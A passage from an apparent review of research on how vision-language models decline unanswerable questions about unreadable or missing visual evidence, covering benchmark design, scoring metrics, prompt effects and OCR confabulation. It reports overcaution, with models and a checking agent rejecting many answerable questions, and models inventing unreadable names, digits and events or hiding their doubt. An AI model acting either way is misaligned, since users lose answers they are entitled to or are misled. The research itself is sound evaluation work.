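Checking legibility in the resized image avoids errors from judging a file the model never received. It can't guarantee that the model can read what people can, because the vision encoder may still lose detail. The tester should also record whether the original file was legible, because a system that can zoom in on the original should do so before it reports that it can't read the item.

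### Twins and give-away cues

Each unreadable item needs a readable counterpart that is otherwise as similar as possible. If a model declines to read a blurred total on a receipt, it may be responding to the blur, or it may decline most questions about receipts. Its reply to a similar receipt with a sharp total helps distinguish these two explanations.

For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of closely matched test items, each a video with a question. In half of the pairs, one video shows how a scene turns out, while the other hides the outcome behind a wall or ends before it happens. In the other half, the video stays the same and only the question changes. The simulator gives a known correct answer for every answerable item. The pairs test missing events rather than illegible detail, but a tester could make pairs of receipts in the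 same way.

Even when answerable and unanswerable items are closely matched, they can contain shortcuts that reveal which is which. To look for these, He and Chen trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it received only part of each item, either the question and any answer options without the image, or the image without the question. If a probe can predict from one part alone whether an item is answerable, a model may be able to do so without comparing the question with the image.

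On TUBench's table questions, the image-only probe was right 99.67 percent of the time. Every table with blanked cells was paired with an unanswerable question and every intact table with an answerable one, so the probe only had to detect the blanks. A model could get a perfect score on these items by declining whenever a cell is empty, even if it would also decline questions about the remaining cells. The wall in TRAPSBench could provide a similar cue.

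A question's wording can also reveal the label. On TUBench's photo questions, the question-only probe was 77.93 percent accurate, probably because people writing unanswerable questions ask about different things, such as the exact size of a television. On the MM-UPD questions with the correct option removed, the probe was 99.84 percent accurate. This is a flaw, because nobody should be able to tell that the correct answer is missing without looking at the picture.

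However, a high score without the image isn't always a flaw in the test. In the MM-UPD questions with options from a different question, the mismatch is between the question and its options, so a careful reader wouldn't need the picture either. He and Chen also count their question-only probe's score of 98.10 percent on these questions as leakage.

A probe's accuracy should also be compared with simple guessing. The question-only probe was 61.46 percent accurate on UNK-VQA's blacked-out objects. Always guessing "unanswerable" would have given the same accuracy, because 496 of those 807 questions are unanswerable, so the probe's score alone is not evidence of a leak.

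On VAD-R, both probes scored about 48 percent, slightly below chance. He and Chen had already removed the questions that were easy for the same kind of probe, so the question-only result is less impressive than it looks. A stronger probe, or one based on a different model, might still find cues. He and Chen also say that earlier benchmarks, including MM-UPD, contain hints that models may abstain, although Miyai and colleagues' first setting contains no such hint.

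Real photos can contain shortcuts too. Gurari and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out VizWiz's unanswerable questions from the photos alone. It reached an average precision of 64 out of 100, while a random ranking would score about 29. Adding the question raised this only to 71.7. Some of the photo-only performance is legitimate, since no one can answer a visual question from a completely black photo. But a model could also do fairly well by declining every question about a blurry photo, including those it could answer.

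The way a tester makes the twins determines where the label can leak. TUBench asks the same questions about intact and blanked tables, so the question-only probe scored exactly 50 percent and only the image revealed the label. Its geometry twins share a diagram but have differently worded questions, so the image-only probe scored 50 percent, while the question-only probe scored 77 percent.

A tester can close both routes by crossing images and questions. Suppose that two receipts each have a total and a date in the same size of type. The tester makes the total illegible on the first and the date illegible on the second, then asks for both details from both receipts:

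| | "What is the total?" | "What is the date?" |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt with an illegible total | Unanswerable | Answerable |
| Receipt with an illegible date | Answerable | Unanswerable |

Each receipt now has one answerable question and one unanswerable one, and each wording is answerable for one receipt and unanswerable for another. A model can only succeed by checking whether the detail in question is legible. The tester should blur or shrink that detail instead of covering it with a black box, since a model that recognizes a black box may still fail to detect that a number is too small to read.

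### Scoring both halves

Before calculating a score, the tester has to decide which replies count as declining. Pramono and colleagues used the majority vote of three models, which read only the text of each reply. He and Chen used a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, which was also one of the models they tested. They also calculated a stricter score that gives credit for declining only if the model correctly explains what is missing. The tester also needs a rule for hedged guesses, and the safest choice is to count them separately.

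The requested reply format can cause a model to decline. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked questions with no true answer about impossible scenes and fictional characters, and told models to reply "5" if they judged a question unanswerable. One version of the prompt asked for an option number but listed no options, so 5 was the only number it suggested. With a prompt of this kind, LLaVA declined 96.7 percent of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 97.2 percent of 1,000 answerable questions from another dataset. Without the answerable questions, LLaVA would have looked like the most careful model in the study.

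The basic measures are therefore these three:

- Accuracy is the share of readable items that the model answers correctly.
- Abstention recall is the share of unreadable items that it declines.
- False abstention is the share of readable items that it declines.

Suppose a model gets 100 readable items and 100 unreadable ones. It answers 80 of the readable items correctly and 15 incorrectly, and it declines the other 5. It declines 30 of the unreadable items and invents an answer for the other 70. Its accuracy on readable items is 0.80, its abstention recall is 0.30 and its false abstention rate is 0.05.

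Researchers often combine such results into a single score. Abstention F1 uses abstention recall and precision, which is the share of the model's abstentions that were justified. Here, 30 of its 35 abstentions were, so precision is about 0.86:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.86 × 0.30 / (0.86 + 0.30) ≈ 0.44

Answer-or-abstain accuracy is the share of all items on which the model made the right choice between answering and declining, even if its answer was wrong. The model answered 95 readable items and declined 30 unreadable ones, so it chose correctly on 125 of 200 items, or 62.5 percent.

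Pramono and colleagues propose the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

For this model, PECS is 0.80 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.20. The term in brackets is how much more often the model declines unreadable items than readable ones. It is 0 if the model declines both equally often, and "max" keeps it from going negative.

A model that always declines has an abstention recall of 1, but its false abstention is also 1 and its accuracy is 0, so its PECS is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. The table compares the original model with the always-declining model and two others.

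| Model | Abstention F1 | Answer-or-abstain accuracy | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.44 | 62.5% | 0.20 |
| Always declines | 0.67 | 50% | 0 |
| Never declines, reads every readable item correctly | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Declines like the model above, but reads only 40 items correctly | 0.44 | 62.5% | 0.10 |

The model that always declines is useless, but it has the highest abstention F1 of the four. Neither F1 nor answer-or-abstain accuracy changes when the number of correct readings falls from 80 to 40, but PECS falls by half.

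F1 and answer-or-abstain accuracy also depend on the share of items that are unreadable. If the original model behaved the same way on 1,000 readable items and 100 unreadable ones, its answer-or-abstain accuracy would rise to 89 percent and its F1 would fall to 0.33. A model that never declined would have an even higher answer-or-abstain accuracy, 91 percent. The original model's PECS would still be 0.20, so PECS is easier to compare between tests with different mixtures.

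PECS also has a weakness, since it can penalize a model for being careful. Suppose the original model had declined to answer the 15 readable items that it got wrong. Users would see fewer false answers, but false abstention would rise to 0.20, and PECS would fall from 0.20 to 0.08. This is a serious problem if the model can't read those items, as with the red and green words.

This change would raise a score that subtracts one point for each wrong or invented answer, like the one in the previous section. The original model would score 80 − 15 − 70 = −5, while the more careful one would score 80 − 70 = 10. But this score depends on the penalty the tester chooses for wrong answers and on the number of unreadable items.

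None of these scores takes into account which items are paired. Miyai and colleagues' dual accuracy does, by counting a pair only if the model gets both items right. If the 200 items in the example formed 100 pairs, dual accuracy could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, depending on how often the model declined the counterpart of an item it had read correctly. Dual accuracy can't be worked out from the totals alone, so the tester should publish the result for each pair along with the numbers of correct, wrong and declined replies in each half of the test.

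## How often models decline, with and without being told they may

When a user simply asks about a detail that the image doesn't show, most VLMs give an answer. When the prompt mentions that the question may be unanswerable, the same models decline far more often, but some also decline many questions that can be answered from the image. The size of both effects depends on the model, the wording and the kind of evidence that is missing.

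### Two ways of asking about the same photos

The closest evidence on illegible details comes from VAD-R, the benchmark of unedited photos. He and Chen tested eleven models on its 300 test questions, half of them unanswerable, using two prompts. One prompt contained only the question. The other also asked, "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and required a yes or no reply.

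Given only the question, eight open models declined an average of 11.4 percent of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3 percent. Both groups almost never declined an answerable one. When asked directly whether a question could be answered, the open models recognized 78.0 percent of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9 percent, but they accepted only 77.2 and 68.4 percent of the answerable ones, respectively. The table gives the results for seven of the models, in percent.

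| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, question only | Unanswerable questions recognized, asked outright | Answerable questions wrongly rejected, asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5 | 90.1 | 23.2 |
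| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 25.8 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B are the newest of the eleven models. The three closed models all come from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The Qwen models show little sign of progress in declining without being told they may. Qwen3.8-27B declined only about five more of the 150 unanswerable questions than the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

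The averages for the closed models don't show how much the models differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the highest share of unanswerable questions in the table, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones, so much of its success comes from rejecting most questions of either kind. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.8-27B recognized somewhat fewer unanswerable questions but rejected far fewer answerable ones.

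False rejections matter more in ordinary use than in this test, because the share of users' questions that are unanswerable is presumably lower than the 50 percent in VAD-R. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable. At the average rates for the closed models, asking outright would catch 47 of the 50 but would also reject 300 of the other 950, so only about one rejection in seven would be justified. For GPT-5.4 mini, about one in three would be justified. Some of the false rejections may be correct, since the benchmark's builders checked the answerable questions less thoroughly, but that is unlikely to explain a rate like Claude Haiku's.

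The jump in recognition also doesn't prove that a model had detected the problem when it answered the plain question, because asking about the problem may trigger a check that the model would not otherwise make. He and Chen argue from probes that the relevant information is present inside the model in both cases.

The models declined questions about text more often than questions about counting. Given only the question, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 10 of the 21 unanswerable questions about text and symbols but only 5 of the 63 about counting. Claude Haiku declined 7 and 4, and GPT-5.4 mini declined 6 and 1. This may be because an unreadable word looks blurred, while a partly hidden row of objects still has some that can be counted. Twenty-one text questions are too few to rank the models, but even Gemini, which declined the most, answered about half of them when it could not have read the text.

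A correct refusal can also come with a wrong explanation. One VAD-R question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. He and Chen told Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge whether the evidence was sufficient before answering. It called the question unanswerable, but its stated reason was that the image gave no information about any such billboard. A user who believed this would have no reason to move closer and take another photo.

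### Blurred, darkened and missing evidence

Another benchmark, MM-AQA, includes images that its builders blurred or darkened. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, started from answerable questions in two existing collections and made about half of them unanswerable. The first collection, MMMU, contains college-level exam questions with images, and the second contains questions about long documents. Of the benchmark's 2,079 items, 253 exam questions and 689 document questions are unanswerable.

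Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were tested with two versions of the prompt. The standard version did not mention abstaining. The strong version warned that the user would be imprisoned and fined if the model made mistakes, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" unless it was very confident.

Under the standard prompt, Claude declined 1.2 percent of the unanswerable exam questions and GPT-5 declined 4.9 percent. The strong clause raised these rates to 41.7 and 37.2 percent. Qwen's rate rose less, from 4.0 to 18.2 percent. On the documents, Claude's rate rose from 17.0 to 71.2 percent and GPT-5's from 2.0 to 53.5 percent. Madhusudhan and colleagues report that the clause lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 percent, but GPT-5's accuracy on the exam questions fell 6.5 points, from 68.3 to 61.8 percent.

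The low figures are more striking because of how the researchers selected the items. Two VLMs from the same families as the tested models examined each altered item. Items that both judged unanswerable went into the benchmark, and a person reviewed those on which they disagreed. So for most of these items, closely related models had already recognized the problem when asked to look for it. This selection may also make the results under the strong clause look better than they would on unfiltered items.

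According to the paper's abstract, models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. The detailed results only partly support this conclusion, and they come from a single setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the strong clause and step-by-step reasoning.

| What the researchers changed | Unanswerable items | Share declined |
|---|---|---|
| *Exam questions* | | |
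| Question rewritten to ask for something the image can't show | 65 | 78.5% |
| Question reworded to be ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| Image blurred, darkened or covered with bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| Image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| *Documents* | | |
| Evidence hidden, masked or blurred | 354 | 86.4% |
| Numbers or table columns corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
| Question moved outside the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
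| Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

On the exam questions, Claude declined more often when the image was degraded than when parts of it were missing, the reverse of the abstract's summary. The 17-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so the true gap may be smaller. On the documents, the category with the best result mixes absent and degraded evidence, because the researchers counted blurring a chart as removing evidence. In a separate analysis of the documents, they treated any answer with a stated confidence of 4 or less out of 5 as an abstention. Under that rule, blurred charts were the easiest change to catch, at 96.4 percent.

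Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest a better explanation, that models abstain when something is obviously wrong with the input, such as a hidden page or a nonsensical question. Heavy blur over most of an image is also obvious, but an illegible total on an otherwise clear receipt isn't, because the picture as a whole looks normal. If this explanation is right, models probably do better on the blurred images in MM-AQA than they would on small illegible details, but the benchmark doesn't test this directly.

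In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated images of furnished rooms in which one object hid more and more of another. Questions about the hidden object's position or size became unanswerable when less than 5 percent of it was visible. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, abstention rose only weakly and inconsistently as the object disappeared. This is consistent with the explanation above, because a cabinet in front of a table looks like ordinary furniture rather than a damaged picture.

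### An older result that looks better

GPT-4V seemed to do much better than any of these models in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The study used 600 questions from VizWiz, including 230 that crowd workers had marked unanswerable. The researchers collected answers from six models and from 20 people with experience describing images for blind users. They report that, with default prompts, abstention recall was 82 percent for GPT-4V and 42 percent for Qwen-VL-Chat, while the other four models rarely abstained.

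The 82 percent needs some qualification. The researchers also used a classifier to label the function of each sentence in the answers, including whether it admitted a failure to answer. By this measure, 59 percent of GPT-4V's replies to unanswerable questions contained an admission, as did 38 percent of its replies to answerable ones. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 42 and 11 percent. GPT-4V admitted failure more often, but Qwen-VL-Chat's admissions were more concentrated on the unanswerable questions.

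The human describers admitted failure in 56 percent of their replies to unanswerable questions and 6 percent of their replies to answerable ones. They often added a tentative guess to the admission, for instance that the label was not fully legible but the color suggested pasta sauce. Some of those guesses were probably reasonable, since a question can count as unanswerable even if up to half of the crowd workers answered it. A recall of 100 percent would therefore be the wrong target on this dataset.

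GPT-4V's results are also hard to compare with those on VAD-R and MM-AQA. Many VizWiz photos are visibly blurred or badly framed, and GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, long enough to include remarks about image quality. The classifier counted a reply as an admission even when it also contained an answer. The comparison is therefore not evidence that models have become worse at abstaining since 2024.

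### Permission to say "I don't know"

The strong clause in MM-AQA combines permission to abstain with threats. For TRAPSBench, Pramono and colleagues tried a plainer instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. They compared it with a standard prompt that did not mention abstaining. In these videos, the missing evidence is a hidden or cut-off outcome, not a blurred detail. The table gives averages over three runs, except for Qwen3-VL 8B, which was run once. PECS is accuracy multiplied by the difference between abstention recall and false abstention.

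| Model | Recall, standard prompt | Recall, with permission | False abstention, with permission | PECS, standard → with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 4.9% | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 2.8% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 1.4% | 0.064 → 0.400 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% | 0.018 → 0.224 |
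| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |

When most of the larger models were told they could decline, their accuracy on the answerable videos stayed within about two points, and false abstention stayed at or below 5.5 percent. The small models benefited much less from being told. Gemma 4 E4B declined far more unanswerable items, but it also declined a quarter of the answerable ones.

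These averages overstate how often the models decline when visual evidence is missing, because half of the unanswerable items are fully visible videos with a faulty question. In an evaluation that separated the two under the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6 percent of questions with a false premise, such as a ball of a color that didn't appear, but only 6.5 percent of questions about videos that ended too early. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 14.9 and 1.3 percent. Permission to decline also helps when visual evidence is missing. On the videos with a wall, it raised the recall of Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning from 21.9 to 88.9 percent.

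False abstention was much less common on TRAPSBench than on VAD-R, where the closed models rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. In TRAPSBench, a model that declines gives up the chance to answer, while on VAD-R it only had to say yes or no. The answerable videos in TRAPSBench also show the outcome plainly, whereas the answerable questions in VAD-R are often about fine detail. Requests about small print also involve fine detail, so an instruction may cause more false abstention on them than on the TRAPSBench videos.

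Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested models on two long-standing tasks, spotting anomalous images and classifying ambiguous ones. Newer and larger models did better than older ones but still tended to classify unclear images when instructed to classify. For everyday photos like those in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, telling the models to abstain when uncertain made them almost perfectly robust in several settings. The same instruction did not work reliably for classifying galaxies by shape, which Wang and Nalisnick attribute to the models' lack of specialized knowledge.

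This suggests that an instruction helps only when the model can distinguish clear images from unclear ones. A model that can recognize dogs can detect when a picture doesn't show one clearly, but it may be unable to identify what would make a galaxy's shape uncertain. Illegible text falls somewhere in between. Models are trained on a great deal of text, but a shrunken digit can resemble several real digits without looking strange. The success on ImageNet therefore doesn't guarantee similar results on receipts.

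### Wording and position

Instructions that seem to ask for the same thing can have quite different effects. The most detailed comparison is in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open models. Its questions are unanswerable because they depend on missing context, assume something false, ask for a subjective judgment or are too vague. None of these reasons involves legibility, so the study is evidence about how models respond to instructions in general.

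The researchers compared three instructions. The first told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The second was deliberately irrelevant and told it to refuse only harmful requests. The third was vague: "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why." Each instruction came either before or after the question. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the refusal rate.

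| Instruction | InternVL3-2B, before / after | InternVL3-8B, before / after | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the evidence is insufficient | +27.0 / +19.4 | +38.9 / +30.8 | +30.3 / +45.2 |
| Refuse harmful requests | +13.2 / +10.3 | +6.3 / +0.2 | −1.6 / −2.3 |
| Refuse what should not be answered | +41.4 / +33.1 | +30.9 / +18.4 | +21.6 / +27.3 |

For the two larger models, the instruction about evidence worked best. For InternVL3-2B, the vague one added far more refusals, and even the irrelevant one added 13 points when it came first. Some of this model's extra refusals therefore seem to be a reaction to being told to refuse, not a result of examining the evidence. Every question in this comparison was unanswerable, so the figures don't show how many good answers the instructions would have suppressed.

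The position of the instruction also mattered, but the better position varied by model. The instruction about evidence worked better before the question for both InternVL3 models, by about 8 points, and better after it for Qwen, by 15 points. The published instructions refer to "the following" question or request. If the researchers used the same words in both positions, the instruction made less sense when it came last, which could explain part of the difference for InternVL3.

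More individual replies changed than these totals show. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 7.6 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and refusing on 17.6 percent of the questions. The net change was smaller because some switches went in each direction. A developer who compares only the overall refusal rates of two prompts could miss that the model makes different mistakes with each.

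Telling a model to rely on the image is no substitute for telling it that it may abstain. Asadi and colleagues tried an instruction to rely on the image that gave models no way to report a lack of evidence, and it made most of them invent missing images more often.

Zhang and colleagues found that structured prompting helped models with unanswerable questions about hidden objects but reduced their accuracy on answerable ones. Pramono and colleagues also tried changing only the output format, requiring a reason and a final answer in separate fields, but this did not reliably help. Results were mostly close to those of the standard prompt. GPT-5 with high reasoning stayed at 10 percent recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 49 to 54 percent, and LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 35 to 15 percent.

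### A second agent that checks the answer

A system can use a second model to check the first one's answers, rather than rely on the first to abstain. Madhusudhan and colleagues gave a second agent the question, the evidence and the proposed answer, which it could approve or replace with "I Don't Know". They prompted it to look for flaws and to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining.

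The table compares this arrangement with a single model on the exam questions. False abstention and PECS are calculated from the paper's accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model and setup | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% | about 0% | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong clause | 59.7% | 41.7% | 5% | 0.22 |
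| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second agent | 38.2% | 82.9% | 50% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% | 1% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5, strong clause | 61.8% | 37.2% | 11% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, second agent | 53.6% | 61.7% | 22% | 0.21 |

The second agent caught many more unanswerable questions than the strong clause did, but it also led the system to withhold many answers that would probably have been right. With Claude in both roles, the system withheld half of the answers to answerable questions. Accuracy fell by 22.5 points, so a little under half of the withheld answers would probably have been right. With GPT-5, the system withheld fewer answers, but roughly 70 percent of those it newly withheld would have been right. Measured by PECS, the second agent improved on the strong clause for GPT-5 but not for Claude.

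Some of this loss comes from the design, which required the second agent to reply "I Don't Know" whenever it judged an answer wrong, even if the image was clear. To distinguish an illegible image from a wrong first answer, a system would need a separate outcome for each.

The researchers also let the agents exchange up to three rounds of comments. This restored GPT-5's accuracy to 59.1 percent, but abstention recall fell to 45.8 percent. More discussion gave the first agent more chances to defend or revise its answers, including those to unanswerable questions.

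### Step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In MM-AQA, a general instruction to reason step by step made almost no difference to how often models declined unanswerable questions. Under the standard prompt, abstention recall on the exam questions went from 1.2 to 1.6 percent for Claude and from 4.9 to 4.8 percent for GPT-5.

An instruction to reason about the evidence had a much larger effect. When Madhusudhan and colleagues told Claude to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer, it declined 62.8 percent of the unanswerable exam questions and scored 64.3 percent accuracy on the answerable ones. Both figures were higher than with the threats in the strong clause. On the documents, the same instruction raised recall to 82.8 percent but reduced accuracy from 67.3 percent under the standard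 prompt to 46.4 percent. The instruction both permitted abstention and directed the reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Built-in reasoning also has mixed effects. In TRAPSBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49 percent of the unanswerable items with reasoning and 34 percent without it. Under the standard prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29 percent and the ordinary version 38 percent. When told they could say "I don't know", the reasoning version declined more, at 74 percent compared with 66 percent. GPT-5 under the standard prompt declined 12 percent with no reasoning, 9 percent with medium and 10 percent with high. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how a model learned to reason. However, the two Qwen versions also had different training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

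The researchers classified about 100 invented answers from each of six models. Between 87 and 99 percent of these answers described something that was not in the video, such as a collision behind the wall, rather than just drawing a bad conclusion from what was visible. In 24 percent of the cases from the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the highest rate among the six models, the written reasoning included doubt that the final answer left out.

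## Finding invented words and digits in a transcription

A finished transcription usually doesn't show where the model was uncertain. Errors from older text-recognition engines, such as Tesseract and Kraken, are easier to see because these engines rely much less on knowledge of language. Where they fail, they often leave noise such as "T0ta1", while a VLM is more likely to leave a real word or a well-formed amount.

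OCR programs also misread words as other real words, but VLMs do it more often. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open VLMs with Tesseract and Kraken on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. When the VLMs misread the letters of a Greek word, the result was another real word 27 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Kraken and 21 percent for Tesseract. In Arabic, the figures were 45 percent for the VLMs, 22 percent for Kraken and 34 percent for Tesseract. A good spell checker would therefore catch most of the VLMs' Greek misreadings and a little over half of the Arabic ones. It would not catch any wrong digits, because a wrong number looks as normal as the right one.

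### One wrong digit in 500 characters

The usual measure of a transcription's quality is the character error rate (CER). It is the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn the transcription into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of characters in the correct text.

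Suppose an invoice has 500 characters and a total of $1,840.00, which a model transcribes as $7,840.00. If that is the only error, the character error rate (CER) is 1/500, or 0.2 percent, but a customer who pays from the transcription overpays by $6,000. A second system gets the total right, so the customer pays the correct amount, but it transcribes a capital "I" as a small "l" in ten places, as in "lnvoice". Its CER is 2 percent, ten times as high.

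Word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words in place of characters. If the invoice has 80 words, the wrong total gives a WER of 1.25 percent, but so would a wrong word in the footer.

Both rates require the correct text, so they can be used to measure a system's accuracy on test documents but not to find a mistake in a new invoice. They also have no upper limit, because a model can keep adding text. In the Arabic tests, one VLM, LightOnOCR, got stuck repeating itself on 49 lines, and its CER on those lines averaged 6,894 percent. A few such failures can greatly raise an average, so studies often report the median as well.

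### Names that were never on the page

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from a Uruguayan archive that dates mainly from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The pages are mostly typewritten reports, scanned from microfilm in pure black and white, with heavy noise. Human-rights investigators use such archives to identify victims, so a wrong name can do harm. The table gives error rates in percent for six of the systems.

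| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General VLM | 1.72 | 11.17 | 5.01 |
| Gemma 4 | General VLM | 3.27 | 10.06 | 9.40 |
| Surya-OCR | VLM for documents | 4.00 | 8.87 | 11.38 |
| DocTR | Conventional engine | 5.74 | 10.23 | 25.15 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | VLM for documents | 6.20 | 22.45 | 16.14 |
| Tesseract | Conventional engine | 11.86 | 20.92 | 29.63 |

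Gardella and colleagues conclude that VLMs consistently beat conventional engines. That is true of the median WER, but DocTR had a lower median CER than two of the VLMs and a lower mean than Qwen 3.6 with reasoning. Qwen's mean is more than six times its median, which suggests it read most pages very well and failed badly on a few.

Some failures, such as skipped passages and endless repetition, raise the error rate sharply, but others barely affect it. For example, models replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, mostly where the print was clear, so these were misreadings. In lists of people, they also added names that were not on the page.

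The study also includes a clear case of confabulation, in which most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words for a patch of a page that contained no recoverable text. The researchers had told every model that accepted a free-form prompt not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from their language priors.

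The models also corrected the typists' spelling, but unpredictably. Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas" to the correct Spanish word for bees, "abejas", yet kept the misspelling "permamentes". One preserved typo therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the page is faithful. Gardella and colleagues give examples of all these failures but don't count them, so their study shows that a low error rate can hide invented names, but not how often this happens.

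### Measuring how much each word owes to the image

To test how much the systems depend on familiar spelling, Karamolegkou and colleagues altered Greek texts, printed them as clean page images, and scored the transcriptions against the altered text. In the harshest version, they shuffled the letters of each sentence but kept the word lengths. This raised the median CER by 2.8 percentage points for Kraken and 6.1 for Tesseract, but by 12.6 to 42.5 points for the five VLMs. Shuffling whole words raised it by at most 0.6 points. The pattern was similar in Arabic.

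Expectations about spelling therefore matter more here than expectations about word order. The result doesn't prove that the VLMs were restoring familiar words. The researchers point out that the models may simply be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences.

A second measurement looks at each token the model wrote. The researchers calculated the token's probability with the image and again without it, keeping the prompt and the preceding output the same. They call the difference image gain:

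gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

A gain of 0 means the image made no difference. With natural logarithms, a gain of 2 means the image made the token about seven times more likely.

When the document model olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong Greek word, the median gain was only 0.17, so it would have written much the same thing without the page. For the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, so its wrong words depended considerably on the image.

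Low gain doesn't reliably mark invented words. Qwen3-VL-8B's correct Greek tokens had a median gain of 0.45, lower than that of its wrong words, because much of any text is predictable from what comes before. In Arabic, its correct tokens had the higher gain. Calculating gain also requires access to token probabilities with and without the image, and the researchers could do it for only three of the five VLMs.

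### Rewriting text that is perfectly legible

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, by Lee, Mohta and colleagues at Amazon, measures a related fault: how often models rewrite text they can see. The researchers took 1,706 documents, misspelled some of the words on purpose and rendered the pages as images. Because the text is legible, the experiment doesn't show what models do with text they can't see.

In one version, the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking ones, turning "standard" into "stsnbard". The table shows results for this version on papers from arXiv, a research archive. F1 combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the document's words that the model found. The last column covers only the altered words that a model got wrong.

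| System | Change in F1 (points) | Errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −14.2 | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −12.4 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | −8.5 | 38% |
| MinerU 2.5 | −7.6 | 50% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | −2.9 | 63% |
| GLM-OCR | −1.6 | 66% |
| Tesseract | −0.2 | 15% |

Across all the alterations and measures, Tesseract never lost more than about 1.3 points. It was the only conventional pipeline Lee and colleagues tested, though they present this result as a property of such pipelines in general. Not every restored word reflects a language prior. Even Tesseract restored 15 percent of the words it got wrong, presumably because it sometimes mistook a look-alike letter for the original.

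The larger Qwen model lost slightly less accuracy than the smaller one, but more of its errors were restorations. So a better model may make fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to notice.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean. On the English pages, misspellings raised the WER of two conventional engines by at most 0.72 points. The increase was larger for most general VLMs, and was as high as 6.9 points for InternVL3.5-4B. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, with an increase of at most 0.23 points, so a VLM can transcribe misspelled text without rewriting it.

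The follow-up also found that scrambling some words led to mistakes on others. When the researchers scrambled letters in about 7 percent of the words, Qwen3-VL-4B made mistakes on the untouched words 7.3 times as often as on clean pages. One silently corrected typo is therefore a reason to suspect the rest of the page.

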